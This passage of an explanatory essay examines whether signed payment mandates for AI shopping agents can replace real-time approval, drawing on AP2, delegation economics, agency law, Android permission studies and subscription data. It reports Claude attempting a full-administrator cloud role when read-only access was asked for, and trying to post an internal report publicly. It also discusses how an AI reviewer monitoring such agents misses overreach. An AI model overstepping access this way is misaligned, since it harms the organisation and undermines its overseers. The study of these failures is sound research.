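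| Paid by Wednesday night | Execution date: no later than 11:59 p.m. | Credential provider and card network |
| Tied to this Checkout Mandate | Reference | Credential provider and card network |

On Wednesday morning, the fare for the Friday flight that lands at 7:10 p.m. falls to $540. The agent closes both mandates for that ticket. The credential provider confirms that 54,000 cents is within the range, the airline is an allowed payee and the date is acceptable, so it releases a token. The airline finds the itinerary on the signed list and sells one ticket.

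Now suppose the agent chooses a $480 flight with the same airline, but the flight lands on Saturday. The credential provider still releases the token, because the price, payee and date all comply and the provider doesn't see the itinerary. The airline compares the identifier with the three on the list, finds no match and returns an error without charging the card. The Saturday ticket would have passed if the mandate had contained only a spending limit, a category and a time period, which are the parameters OpenAI has proposed for its wallet.

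AP2 requires the airline to make this check, even though the airline would profit from selling the Saturday ticket. If the airline ignored the check, the signed mandate would show it. But this protection is less independent than the price limit, which can be enforced by a wallet or card network that has no ticket to sell.

A list of itineraries also excludes any suitable flight that the airlines add on Tuesday. The user might prefer an "arrive by" constraint, but AP2 doesn't include one. Its execution-date constraint covers only the payment date. Developers can define new constraints by giving each a unique name, a format and a method of evaluation. A merchant whose software doesn't recognise a constraint must treat it as failed, and can then return the purchase to the user for approval. This prevents purchases on unchecked terms, but it means that a mandate works without interruption only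 if merchants have implemented its constraints.

Even a price limit needs an exact definition. AP2 defines the cap on a single purchase as a whole number of cents, yet one of its examples sets the cap at 100.50. AP2 states no unit for the repeated-purchase budget, but its example of 1000.00 looks like dollars. If one company wrote 60000 to mean $600 and another read it as $60,000, both signatures would still be valid.

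### Terms that need judgement

Code can check a price, a date or a seller because each check compares two recorded values. The merchant signs the basket, so the agent can't change the price on the way to the wallet. The values can still be wrong at the source, as when an airline publishes the wrong arrival time, but the comparison gives the same answer every time.

Other terms have no single value to compare. AP2's documentation gives the example of a user who wants two concert tickets "close to the main stage" for no more than $1,000. Code can check the price, but it can check the location only after someone has decided which seats count as close and listed their identifiers.

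Most terms that require judgment can be similarly translated into precise rules, but the rules only approximate what the user meant. "A reasonable layover" might become "under three hours", which rules out an easy connection of three hours and ten minutes but allows a two-hour connection between different airports. "The usual groceries" might become "every item in at least three of the last five orders", and the agent would then keep buying baby food after the child had outgrown it.

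The alternative is to have a second AI model judge whether an action fits what the user meant. AP2 doesn't allow this for the checks on a mandate, but Claude Code's auto mode works this way. In tests Anthropic published in March 2026, the reviewing model blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of the 52 overreaching ones.

Seventeen per cent of 52 is about nine actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. The 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the sample excludes overreach that nobody noticed. The reviewer may do worse on those cases.

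In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer correctly identified the danger but then treated an earlier remark as consent to more than it covered. One user had told the agent to "clean up the PR", meaning a set of proposed code changes. The reviewer accepted this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the recorded history of the code. In other cases it treated approval of one action as approval of similar ones. Anthropic tried changing the reviewer's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

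A reviewer would have the same kind of trouble with purchases. A user who says "get whatever we need for Saturday" has agreed to some spending, but may not have agreed to a $300 barbecue. The reviewer has to decide how far the consent extends, and Anthropic's reviewer made most of its mistakes on that question.

The error rates also depend on how strict the reviewer is. Anthropic's reviewer first runs a fast filter that errs toward blocking, then a slower step that reasons about whatever the filter flags. The filter alone missed only 6.6% of the overreaching actions but blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones. Adding the second step cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. If a mandate used only a strict filter and asked the user about everything it flagged, the user would get about eight or nine unnecessary questions for every hundred harmless purchases. That might be worthwhile for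 nonrefundable purchases, but these rates come from coding and could be quite different for shopping.

A second model is also a less independent check than a bank checking a number. Anthropic shows its reviewer only the user's messages and the agent's commands, to keep the agent from arguing for approval. But the reviewer was also a Claude model, and two models from one developer may misread an instruction in the same way.

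The second premise therefore holds only partly for judged terms. A mandate can reduce the harm by placing a judged term inside limits that code enforces. If the reviewer misreads "close to the main stage", the user gets poor seats but still pays no more than $1,000.

### Acting, asking and abstaining

Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, propose a formal way to combine these different terms. Their "delegation envelope" is the set of actions that an agent may take without asking, and it plays the same role as a mandate's scope. An action *a*, from the set *A* of everything the agent could do, belongs to the envelope *D* if it passes four tests:

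*D* = { *a* ∈ *A* : σ(*a*) ∧ ε(*a*) ∧ π(*a*) ∧ ι(*a*) }

The symbol ∧ means "and". The four tests are whether the action is what the user asked for (σ), whether the agent relied on permitted and current information (ε), whether it followed a permitted method (π), and whether it had the authority to act (ι). The agent acts if the action is inside the envelope, asks if it is at the boundary, and abstains or refers the matter to a person if it is outside.

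Armesto and Kolb apply this to an employee whose meeting has moved. The agent may rebook a domestic trip in the same cabin if the fare rises by no more than $200, according to airline data less than 15 minutes old. If the increase is close to that limit, the agent asks first. For an international trip or a larger increase, it needs approval before buying anything.

Each test in the formula gives a yes or a no, so every action is either inside the set or outside it, and the formula doesn't define "close to the cap". A working mandate would need two thresholds. For example, the agent could act up to $180, ask between $180 and $200, and refer anything larger to a manager.

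The second version of the envelope allows for uncertainty about whether an action passes the tests:

*D*α = { *a* ∈ *A* : Pr[ σ(*a*) ∧ ε(*a*) ∧ π(*a*) ∧ ι(*a*) | *h*, *K* ] ≥ α(*R*(*a*)) }

Here *K* stands for the terms and *h* for what has happened so far. *R*(*a*) measures how serious the action *a* is, and α is the confidence that an action of that seriousness requires. The required confidence never falls as the seriousness rises. It might be 90% for a refundable ticket and 99% for a nonrefundable one. When the agent's software is 95% confident that a ticket passes all four tests, it buys the ticket if it is refundable and asks for approval first if it is not.

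The required probability applies to passing all four tests together, which makes it stricter than it looks. If an action has a 97% chance of passing each test, and the tests are independent, its chance of passing all four is 0.97⁴, or about 89%. At that probability, the agent would have to ask even about the refundable ticket.

Someone also has to estimate the probability. If the agent does, it is again checking its own work. A separate reviewer could do it instead, but Anthropic's results suggest that a reviewer's confidence could be misplaced in the cases where consent is unclear. Armesto and Kolb present a framework and proposals for testing it, but report no results from a working system.

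Their analysis of sequences of actions is easier to apply. It shows that each action can stay within the permitted limits while the sequence as a whole does not. For example, an employee may be allowed to draft payments and to approve them, but not to do both for the same payment. Terms for single actions can't prevent this, so a mandate also needs terms for sequences. The simplest is a total budget.

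They also prove that making any of the four tests stricter can only shrink the envelope, provided the set of possible actions stays the same. A user can therefore lower a spending cap without accidentally authorising something new. Giving the agent a new tool could authorise something new, because the old terms may allow uses that the user never considered.

### Who drafts the terms, and what a signature proves

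All of AP2's checks compare a purchase with the signed terms, and the shopping agent drafts those terms. If the agent takes "home by Friday evening" to include an airport an hour farther away, it may list a flight to that airport in the terms. The airline will later find the flight listed there and sell the ticket. The checks would have caught the mistake if the agent had made it at the time of purchase, but because it is in the signed terms, they treat it as authorised by the user.

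AP2 doesn't specify how an agent should work out what the user wants. The agent repeats back the task and the Trusted Surface displays the terms, but a person still has to notice any error. This review happens earlier and less often than with real-time approval, which should help, since people seem to read occasional prompts more carefully than frequent ones. But in Yan's experiment, even people reading plain descriptions of everyday actions stopped only about 60% of those they hadn't asked for. Nobody has measured how often people catch a wrong or missing term in a mandate.

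A missing term is probably harder to notice than a wrong one, because nothing on the screen draws attention to it. The Trusted Surface could help by asking the user directly for the price limit, the airport and the latest arrival time, and by showing the original request beside the agent's draft. The agent would then have fewer chances to distort the most important terms.

The signature proves that someone approved a particular set of terms and that nobody has altered them since, but it doesn't prove that the person understood them. For example, the Trusted Surface might display three flight numbers, and the user could approve them with a fingerprint without knowing where each flight lands.

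The user doesn't always sign the mandate. In one of AP2's two models, the user signs with a digital credential, such as one from a card issuer. In the other, the agent's provider obtains the user's consent on its own screen and signs with its own key, so merchants and wallets must trust the provider's assurance that the user agreed. The signature would be just as valid if the provider's screen displayed the terms badly or left one out.

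## How much a person can decide in advance

The substitution claim's third premise is that the principal can say in advance what is acceptable. Every check on a mandate compares an action with the mandate's terms, so a mandate protects users only against problems they thought of. The Monday mandate for the flight set a price, three itineraries, two airlines and a deadline, but had no term for a strike at one of the airlines or a fare that excludes a suitcase.

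### No contract covers every event

Economists have long studied this difficulty in agreements between people. A complete contract would settle what each party must do in every possible situation. Real contracts are "usually, and maybe necessarily, incomplete" (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018, *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*). People can't imagine every event, and describing even the ones they can imagine takes more time than most agreements are worth. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that the goals people give AI systems are incomplete in the same way. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) also describes complete contracts as infeasible for AI systems, because real uses involve too many situations for anyone to specify the right action in each.

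Residual control is economists' term for the right to decide matters that a contract leaves open. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI advice to managers, recounts the theory that this right governs whatever the written terms don't cover. With real-time approval, the user keeps the right until the moment of payment, whereas a mandate gives it to the agent for every matter the terms don't mention, unless a step-up returns the matter to the user.

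An agent can also exploit the gaps without any bad intent. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's observation that a system pursuing an incomplete goal will often push whatever the goal omits to an extreme. If the only goal is a low fare, the agent may choose a 14-hour layover to save $6. Blycha and colleagues describe an agent that runs an online shop under a limit on transaction values and a list of approved trading partners. The agent could set misleading prices and still comply with both terms.

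### Rules and standards

A person who foresees a problem can write either a rule or a standard for it. A rule fixes the answer beforehand, as in "no more than $600". A standard, such as "a reasonable price", names a quality and leaves someone to judge it when the case arises. Rules take more work to write and less to apply, so they suit decisions that recur often, such as a weekly grocery order. For rare or varied decisions, writing a rule for each case may take more work than it saves.

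Rules fail predictably, as when the $600 limit blocks a perfect flight at $605 and allows a dreadful one at $595. A standard can handle both flights, and others that nobody foresaw, but it postpones part of the decision until the agent acts. The user must then either rely on the agent's judgment or go back to approving individual purchases.

Blycha and colleagues propose pairing a rule with a standard. Code checks the rule, and an AI model compares the action with the standard. If the action meets the rule but appears to violate the standard, a person decides whether it goes ahead. The $595 flight with a night in an airport would go to the user for approval, even though nobody had set a limit on layovers. The proposal depends on the model recognising the violation, and they have not yet measured how much it reduces errors.

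Some wishes are hard to express in either form. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) gives the example of designing "a compelling logo", where success is a matter of preference and a person typically has to give feedback over several rounds. Someone buying a sofa or a gift may also discover what they want only by looking at the options.

### How human agents fill the gaps

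People who act for others rarely have complete instructions, and the law doesn't expect complete instructions. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) sets out principles that American courts often follow. The central one is actual authority, the power to act for a principal. An agent has actual authority if, when acting, the agent reasonably believes from the principal's words or conduct that the principal wants the agent to act that way.

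Actual authority differs from a mandate checked by code because the agent must hold this belief at the time it acts. Suppose a client tells a human travel agent on Monday to book a Friday flight, and on Wednesday the travel agent learns that the trip has been cancelled. The travel agent can no longer reasonably believe that the client wants the ticket, even though the client never withdrew the instruction. Under the Restatement, authority ends when circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer agree. A digitally signed mandate would still be valid on Wednesday unless its terms covered cancelled trips.

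Actual authority also covers acts that are "necessary or incidental" to the principal's objectives, as the agent reasonably understands them. Open Casebook, a collection of legal teaching materials, gives the example of a request to repair a car's brakes. The owner doesn't have to authorise each turn of the wrench. The request presumably also covers ordering the parts, but it doesn't cover opening a laboratory to develop new braking technology.

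The law is stricter about advance consent when the agent has a conflict of interest. An agent may not, for example, take a hidden commission from a hotel. The principal can consent to a specific transaction that involves a conflict, or to a specified type of transaction expected in the ordinary course of the relationship. But the agent must act in good faith and disclose the facts that would reasonably affect the principal's decision. Permission to do whatever the agent likes would not meet these conditions.

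These duties don't automatically apply to AI agents. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) reports an apparent consensus that AI agents cannot be agents in the legal sense. One reason, according to *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), is that a legal agent agrees to act under the principal's control, which software doesn't do. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) therefore treats agency law as a source of ideas for designing AI agents, and warns that granting software legal personhood could shield companies from liability.

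### Whether an AI agent can read between the lines

Even without legal authority, an AI agent might infer a user's wishes well enough to fill gaps in a mandate. A language model can infer that someone with dinner plans on Friday probably doesn't want to land at midnight. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that people fill gaps in contracts with terms implied by law and culture, and propose research on AI systems that could do the same.

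Two incidents at Anthropic show how such a reading can fail. When an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, it tried to use a role with full administrative control of the company's cloud account. In another session, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. Each action served the stated objective, but a sensible employee would have known that the company would object. An automated reviewer called auto mode stopped both. Anthropic chose these examples to illustrate the reviewer's successes, so they don't show how common such mistakes are. The reviewer has also interpreted users' consent too broadly.

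A human assistant who is unsure can ask, and risks their job and reputation by guessing wrong. Tomašev and colleagues use the term "zone of indifference" for the range of instructions that someone carries out without questioning them. In current AI systems, they write, this zone includes any request that doesn't trigger a safety restriction. They want agents to recognise when a permitted request is too ambiguous and to ask a person. That would help only if the agent noticed the ambiguity, and Claude apparently saw no reason to ask before choosing the administrative role. It is therefore reasonable to rely on an AI agent's interpretation of an instruction when it chooses between two refundable tickets, but not when it grants access to a company's cloud account.

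### A model of how much freedom to give

An agent may also understand the principal perfectly and still pursue a different goal. In the 1970s the economist Bengt Holmström asked how much discretion to give a decision-maker who is, as *The Economics of Convex Function Intervals* (2025) puts it, better informed but potentially biased. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) studies a principal who commits to a set of permitted decisions and lets the agent choose among them. This set corresponds to the scope of a mandate.

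Suppose an agent books hotels for a company. Let θ be the right amount to spend on a trip, where 0 means nothing, 1 means $1,000, and every amount in between is equally likely. The agent learns θ from the details of the trip, but the company doesn't know θ when it writes the terms. Perhaps because its provider earns commissions, the agent always aims to spend *b* more than θ, where *b* is at most 1/2. The loss from a booking is the square of the difference between the amount spent and θ, so a $300 error counts nine times as much as a $100 error.

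If the agent chooses freely, it spends θ + *b* every time and the loss is always *b*². The company can do better with a spending cap, and *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022) explains that the best mandate in this setting allows any amount up to a cap. The best cap is 1 − *b*, which reduces spending on trips where θ is above 1 − 2*b*. The right amount for those trips averages 1 − *b*, so no other single amount would give them a lower average loss.

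With *b* = 0.3, the cap is $700. When the right amount is below $400, the agent overspends by the full $300. Between $400 and $700, the cap reduces the overspending. Above $700, the agent spends too little, by up to $300. On those expensive trips the company and the agent would both prefer a higher limit, but the agent would also use it to overspend on cheaper trips.

The expected loss under the mandate combines the share of trips below the cap, 1 − 2*b*, with the share at the cap, 2*b*. The average squared error at the cap is *b*²/3, which gives:

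(1 − 2*b*)*b*² + 2*b* × *b*²/3 = *b*² − 4*b*³/3

Now suppose a person approves each booking instead, catching and correcting the error with probability *q*. Each review costs *c* in time and attention, measured in the same units as the loss. The expected loss is then (1 − *q*)*b*² + *c*. The mandate is better when:

*q* < 4*b*/3 + *c*/*b*²

The table shows the reviewer's break-even catch rate, below which the mandate is better. The last column assumes that each review adds a loss of 0.005, about the same as a $71 error.

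| Agent's bias (*b*) | Loss with free choice | Loss with the best cap | Break-even catch rate, free review | Break-even catch rate, review costs 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 ($100) | 0.010 | 0.009 | 13% | 63% |
| 0.2 ($200) | 0.040 | 0.029 | 27% | 39% |
| 0.3 ($300) | 0.090 | 0.054 | 40% | 46% |
| 0.5 ($500) | 0.250 | 0.083 | 67% | 69% |

When the bias is small, a cap achieves little, and even a careless reviewer does better if reviewing takes no effort. But reviewing also achieves little in this case, so the cap does better if reviewing takes modest effort. Approval is most likely to do better than a cap when the bias is moderate.

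At *b* = 0.3 and with no review cost, reviewers who caught errors as rarely as Anthropic's 1,053 testers, who refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, would do worse than the cap. Reviewers who caught errors as often as Yan's participants, who blocked 59.6% of unwanted everyday actions, would do better. This comparison favors approval, because both experiments measured refusals, whereas *q* also requires the reviewer to find the right action.

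The company can also use both controls. If the reviewer catches half the errors, the loss is 0.045 with approval alone, 0.054 with the cap alone, and 0.027 with both. The last figure assumes that the reviewer can correct a booking to an amount above the cap, and that the cap still applies when the reviewer misses an error. If a careless tap on "approve" also lifts the cap, the combination is no better than approval alone.

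### Unknown bias, deception and the power to refuse

The company needs to know the bias *b* to set the best cap, and overestimating it can make the cap worse than no cap. Suppose the true bias is $100 but the company believes it is $300 and sets the cap at $700. The expected loss is then about 0.015, compared with 0.010 with no cap. Underestimating the bias makes the cap too loose, but the company is still better off than with no cap. If the true bias is $300 and the company sets the cap for a bias of $100, the expected loss is 0.063, compared with 0.054 under the best cap and 0.090 with no cap.

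The company may also be wrong about which trips are common. *Random Cap* (2026) shows that when the likelihood of different cases changes, a permitted range with a gap can be better than any cap. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) studies a principal who doesn't know these likelihoods and finds that the best rule can combine a default, a gap and a randomly drawn range. Most consumers wouldn't sign a mandate with a random limit, but they may well base a limit on last year's trips and keep it when their travel changes.

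The model also measures every error as a distance on one scale, so it can't account for rare disasters. Deleting a production database differs in kind from going slightly too far, and an average over many bookings is of little use in judging that risk. Approval can help if the person recognises the disaster on the screen, as can a mandate that denies the agent access to the database. A spending cap wouldn't prevent the deletion.

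An agent that misdescribes a trip can make an expensive hotel look appropriate, which reduces *q*, but the cap still holds because it doesn't depend on the agent's description. However, the theory assumes that the agent responds strategically to its limits. If software always overspent by $300 and didn't react to correction, the company could tell it to subtract $300 and would need neither a cap nor a reviewer.

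Approval in the model also includes the power to correct the booking, but many approval screens only let the user accept or refuse. Mylovanov's *Veto-Based Delegation* proves that a veto can achieve as much as any set of permitted actions if the principal chooses the right default after a refusal. A company will probably accept a $900 hotel if refusing it leaves an employee without a room, but it can refuse if the default is an adequate $500 room.

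Vetoes have other advantages that the hotel model omits. *Delegation versus Veto in organizational games of strategic communication* finds that a veto is better than delegation if bad projects are likely enough and the veto deters the agent from pursuing them. A veto would deter an AI agent only if the agent anticipated refusals. Hu and Lei, in *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation*, consider an agent whose preferences don't depend on the facts, like a salesperson who always wants the sale. They find that a veto can be the best arrangement when the principal is more averse than the agent to the risk of departing from the status quo.

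Delegation becomes less attractive as the principal's and agent's aims diverge. *Behavioural feasible set* cites the economist Wouter Dessein's finding that delegation is efficient only when the agent's preferences are close enough to the principal's. In the hotel model, if the agent's bias is $500, the best cap is so strict that the agent spends $500 on every trip, regardless of what it knows about the trip. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* shows that linking decisions can restore some useful discretion. For example, a fixed total for a hotel and a flight lets the agent decide which deserves more money but stops it from overspending on both.

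Limiting an agent to certain kinds of task can help too. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) concludes that it can be rational to delegate some types of problem to an agent whose values differ moderately from the principal's, if the agent is sufficiently more accurate or capable. Delegating every type of problem requires far more trust. A company might, for example, let an agent choose hotels within a budget but not negotiate employment contracts.

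### What phone users agreed to in advance

The model assumes that the principal sets the best possible terms. Research on phone permissions suggests that people often accept terms they neither read nor want. Until 2015, Android users had to accept all of an app's permissions to install it.

In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) surveyed 308 users online and observed 25 in a laboratory as they installed apps. In both studies, only 17% paid attention to the permissions during an installation. Of the laboratory participants, 42% didn't know that permissions existed. Only 3% of the survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what particular permissions allowed. Still, 20% of the laboratory participants could describe a time they cancelled an installation because of its permissions, so the permissions screen did protect a minority.

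*Android Permissions Remystified* (Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues, 2015) compared this advance consent with what users wanted later. The researchers gave 36 people modified phones for a week and recorded 27 million requests by apps for protected resources. About 75% of the requests came when the user had no sign that the app was running. At the end of the week, participants looked at screenshots from moments when an app had accessed sensitive data and said whether they would have prevented it. Thirty of the 36 would have blocked at least one request, and together they would have blocked 149 of the 423 requests they were shown (35%).

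Phones could not realistically ask the user every time, because apps made about 213 requests an hour for the permissions most suitable for a prompt. Apple's phones, and Android from version 6, instead asked when an app first needed a permission and applied the answer to later requests. The user was still setting a rule, but did so with an actual case on the screen.

*The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues, 2017) tested how well each kind of rule matched people's wishes. About once a day, for an average of 32 days, 131 participants were asked on their phones whether they would have allowed a request that an app had just made. They answered 4,224 of these questions and wanted to refuse 60% of the requests. For 47% of participants, the answer tended to depend on circumstances, such as whether the app was visible. The rest either allowed or refused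 almost everything. The table gives the median share of each group's answers that each kind of rule would have matched.

| Rule | Answers depended on circumstances | Answers nearly always the same | All participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything at installation | 44% | 6% | 25% |
| Ask once for each app and permission | 64% | 93% | 85% |
| Ask again when the app on screen or the requesting app's visibility changes | 67% | 99% | 85% |

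Asking at first use worked much better than asking at installation, but it still worked poorly for people whose wishes varied. The more detailed rule in the last row barely helped them, even though it required about 17 questions during the study instead of 12. The rule evidently left out the circumstances that mattered to these people. A mandate with more terms can fail in the same way if the extra terms cover the wrong circumstances.

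The figures probably exaggerate how much people would refuse in practice. Refusals in the study didn't block the app, so participants could say no without losing a feature. More than half of the questions also concerned a single permission, access to information about nearby Wi-Fi networks. Someone who doesn't read an app's permissions may take more care over terms that let an agent spend money.

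Wijesekera and colleagues also built a system that learned from people's past answers and asked only when it was unsure. It predicted their decisions correctly about 95% of the time. This is some evidence that software can fill gaps in a user's instructions when it has many similar decisions to learn from. But one version was right 92% of the time overall and only 75% of the time for people whose answers depended on circumstances.

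### The rules people write for coding agents

Users of Claude Code can write an "allow-rule", which lets the agent run a type of command without asking. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one such rule for shell commands as of June 2026. Unlike the Android users, they decided for themselves what to allow, and many wrote rules that excluded almost nothing.

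Anthropic reports that 5% of users have a rule allowing any shell command, and another 43% have one allowing any command that starts a programming-language interpreter such as Python. The interpreter rule is nearly as broad, because a Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere. Anthropic doesn't specify whether these percentages are of all active users or only of those who wrote rules. If they are of all active users, nearly all rule-writers have a rule this broad. If they are only of rule-writers, about half do.

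Some of these users may have chosen sensibly, for example because the agent was working on a disposable copy of their code. Others may have wanted only to stop the interruptions. A rule written for that purpose shows which prompts annoyed the user, but is weak evidence of which actions the user would accept. In auto mode, Anthropic sets aside the broadest rules so that the automated reviewer can still check the commands, while narrower rules continue to apply.

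Claude Code can present a plan for the user's approval before it starts work. The same users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission prompts, which suggests that people judge a whole plan more carefully than a single command. A plan describes the purpose and main steps of the work, which a user can compare with what they wanted, whereas a command like "python3 setup.py" shows almost nothing about either.

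The comparison has limits, because a user may reject a plan for its technical approach even if nothing in it is unsafe. Plans may also contain more to disagree with. A high rejection rate also does not show that users reject the right plans.

A plan is also easier to judge than most mandates because the agent has already looked into the task and can show the user proposed steps, not just a category of possible actions. A shopping agent could likewise search before it asks for terms. For the Friday flight, it could report on Monday that the direct flights cost about $640, that the cheaper ones involve a long layover, and that one lands at a more distant airport. The user could then decide whether to raise the limit, accept the layover or rule out the airport, options they would not have thought to mention when they typed "under $600".

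## What happens to standing consent in recurring payments

The substitution claim's fourth premise is that standing consent keeps matching what the person wants. But a person's wishes may change while the terms of the mandate stay the same. Recurring payments are the largest test of this premise, because for decades people have let companies take money under earlier consent. The UK alone had 5 billion direct debits in 2025, according to *Market perceptions of Direct Debit* (2026), a report by Pay.UK, which operates the system.

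Most people seem content with direct debit. In a consumer survey for the same report, 92% described their overall experience of it as positive. But this is weak evidence that people still want everything they pay for, because they are unlikely to complain about subscriptions they have forgotten.

### Card replacement as a test of consent

A subscription renews whether or not the subscriber still wants it, so payment records alone can't separate satisfied customers from forgetful ones. To get around this, Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025), in *Selling Subscriptions*, studied what happens when a bank replaces an expired or missing card. The new card has a different expiry date and security code, and sometimes a different number, so the subscription usually ends instead of renewing unless the subscriber gives the seller the new details.

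Einav and colleagues used data from a large US payment card network, covering August 2017 to December 2021. They chose ten large services, including entertainment, newspapers, home security and retail goods, which they could identify only by the letters A to J. Their sample was 635,021 subscriptions held by people whose cards changed 6, 12 or 18 months after they signed up.

In the two months around a card replacement, the share of original subscribers who were still paying fell by about 8 percentage points a month, compared with about 2 points in other months. For service I, it fell by 15 points a month, compared with 1 point. The drop was about the same size whether the new card arrived after 6, 12 or 18 months.

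Some of these people may have moved the subscription to another card instead of cancelling it. The records can't rule this out because they don't link a person's separate accounts. But most people kept using the replacement card much as they had used the old one. Purchases per account fell from 44.2 to 36.8 in the replacement month and rose to 42.1 two months later, and spending on groceries and fuel recovered completely.

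### Forgetting to cancel, or not bothering

People may keep paying because they don't think about the subscription, or because cancelling is too much trouble. Einav and colleagues built a model of each explanation. In both, *v* is what a month of the service is worth to the subscriber, minus its price. It changes from month to month:

*v*ₜ = ρ*v*ₜ₋₁ + εₜ

Here ρ is the proportion of last month's value that carries over, and εₜ is a random change. People sign up when the service is worth more than it costs.

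In the inattention model, a subscriber thinks about the subscription with probability λ each month, and then cancels if *v* is below zero. Otherwise the subscription renews automatically. After a card replacement, every subscriber thinks about it. Estimates of λ averaged 0.18 across the ten services, which means an active decision about once every five or six months. They ranged from 0.045 for service I to 0.502 for service G.

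In the switching-cost model, subscribers think about the service every month, but cancelling takes effort worth κ. They therefore keep a service they no longer want until *v* falls below −κ. After a replacement, renewing takes that effort instead, so they stay only if *v* is above κ.

Einav and colleagues then simulated what sellers would earn from a given group of subscribers without these frictions. When they modeled the friction as inattention, it raised the average seller's revenue by 87%, with a range of 14% to 230% across sellers. When they modeled it as switching costs, the average increase was 120%, with a range of 17% to 259%.

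Service B shows how the effect builds up. Its new subscribers valued it barely more than its price, so a small change of mind could make it a bad purchase. They thought about it in only 18% of months, so the chance of going six months without considering it was 0.82⁶, or about 30%. In the simulation they stayed for 14.2 months on average, compared with 3.9 months if they had thought about it every month. If the service cost $10 a month, the average subscriber would pay $142 instead of $39. The seller's revenue would be 3.3 times as high, slightly less than those totals imply, because the calculation discounts later payments by 1% a month.

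The extra $103 isn't all wasted. In the model, the value a subscriber places on the service can fall below its price in April and recover by June. An attentive subscriber cancels in April and, by assumption, never returns, while an inattentive one still has the service in June, when it is worth the price again. In the data, however, about 20% of accounts that stopped paying for at least two months eventually resumed. The estimates therefore measure sellers' gain from inertia, which is larger than subscribers' loss.

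The result also takes the initial subscribers as given. Einav and colleagues cite a field experiment with a European newspaper in which fewer people signed up when the subscription renewed automatically, so some people evidently expect to forget to cancel. The estimate may instead be too low because some sellers can obtain new card details without asking the customer, so a replacement card prompts fewer decisions than the model assumes. If it prompts only three-quarters of subscribers to decide, the average gain from inattention rises from 87% to 108%.

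The burden seems to fall more heavily on less financially sophisticated people. About 1.4% of the cardholders had at some point taken a cash advance on their card, an expensive way to borrow that researchers treat as a sign of low financial sophistication. Inattention multiplied revenue from this group by 3.27 on average, compared with 1.87 for everyone else, though the figure varied widely between services.

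### How often consent would need renewing

A card's expiry date is an accidental time limit on every subscription charged to it. Einav and colleagues used the inattention model to estimate the effect of deliberate limits, under which subscriptions would end unless customers actively renewed them at regular intervals.

| Active renewal required | Extra revenue from inattention, average of ten services | Extra revenue, service B |
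|---|---|---|
| Never | 87% | 230% |
| Every 24 months | 80% | 217% |
| Every 12 months | 67% | 186% |
| Every 6 months | 49% | 134% |
| Every 3 months | 28% | 75% |
| Every month | 0% | 0% |

An annual renewal would remove less than a quarter of the extra revenue. Most of the divergence between what people agreed to and what they still want happens well within a year, so a one-year mandate is less cautious than it may look beside one with no end date.

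An advantage of real-time approval is that payments for a forgotten subscription stop if the user ignores the request. This doesn't depend on careful reading, though a user who taps "approve" without looking would still pay for an unwanted subscription.

The drawback of stopping by default depends on why people had kept paying. If they had forgotten, requiring them to renew mostly ends subscriptions they didn't want. If cancelling took too much effort, the requirement also ends some they did want, because a subscriber for whom *v* is positive but smaller than κ would let a worthwhile service lapse to avoid the trouble of renewing it. Einav and colleagues think inattention probably matters more than effort, but call the evidence circumstantial. It includes a survey in which nearly 90% of consumers underestimated their monthly spending on subscriptions.

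### Consent obtained by trickery: Amazon Prime

Consent can become outdated without any misconduct by the seller, but in other cases the customer never meant to give it. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Amazon of enrolling millions of people in Prime, its paid membership, without their consent. Some customers reached a button that completed their purchase without clearly stating that it would also enrol them, according to the allegations reported in WTTW News' *Amazon to Pay $2.5 Billion to Settle FTC Allegations*. A button for declining Prime read "No, I don't want Free Shipping." The FTC also alleged that Amazon deliberately made cancelling hard.

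The FTC and Amazon settled on the fourth day of a jury trial that began on 22 September 2025 (Goodwin, *FTC Settles with Amazon over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships*, 2025). Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds. The FTC estimated that unwanted enrolment or delayed cancellation had affected 35 million consumers, so the refunds average about $43 each.

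Amazon did not admit wrongdoing, according to B99.9 FM's *Amazon to pay $2.5 Billion to settle FTC case over Prime enrollment*. Before the trial, it had argued that occasional customer mistakes were inevitable in such a popular programme. The case settled before the jury could decide it, but the company's own documents support part of the accusation. In one, an employee or executive described leading consumers into unwanted subscriptions as "an unspoken cancer". The 35 million includes people who joined willingly and later failed to cancel, so it doesn't show how many people Amazon enrolled by mistake or design.

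A bank or card network couldn't have caught these charges by comparing them with the customer's consent, because the customer had pressed the button and Amazon charged the membership price. The problem was what the customer understood at the time, which a digital signature on an agent's mandate doesn't prove either.

### A valid mandate used harshly: payday lenders

Payday loans are small, expensive loans, usually due on the borrower's next payday. Online lenders collect by debiting the borrower's bank account, using authorization the borrower gives as part of the loan. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB, 2016) studied how more than 330 of these lenders used that authorization over 18 months in 2011 and 2012.

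Half of the borrowers had at least one debit that failed or overdrew their account. Their banks charged them an average of $185 in penalties, or about five or six fees at the typical $34. After a failed debit, lenders tried again three-quarters of the time, although 70% of second attempts and 73% of third attempts also failed. Repeated attempts produced nearly half of the overdraft fees, according to the Consumer Federation of America (2016).

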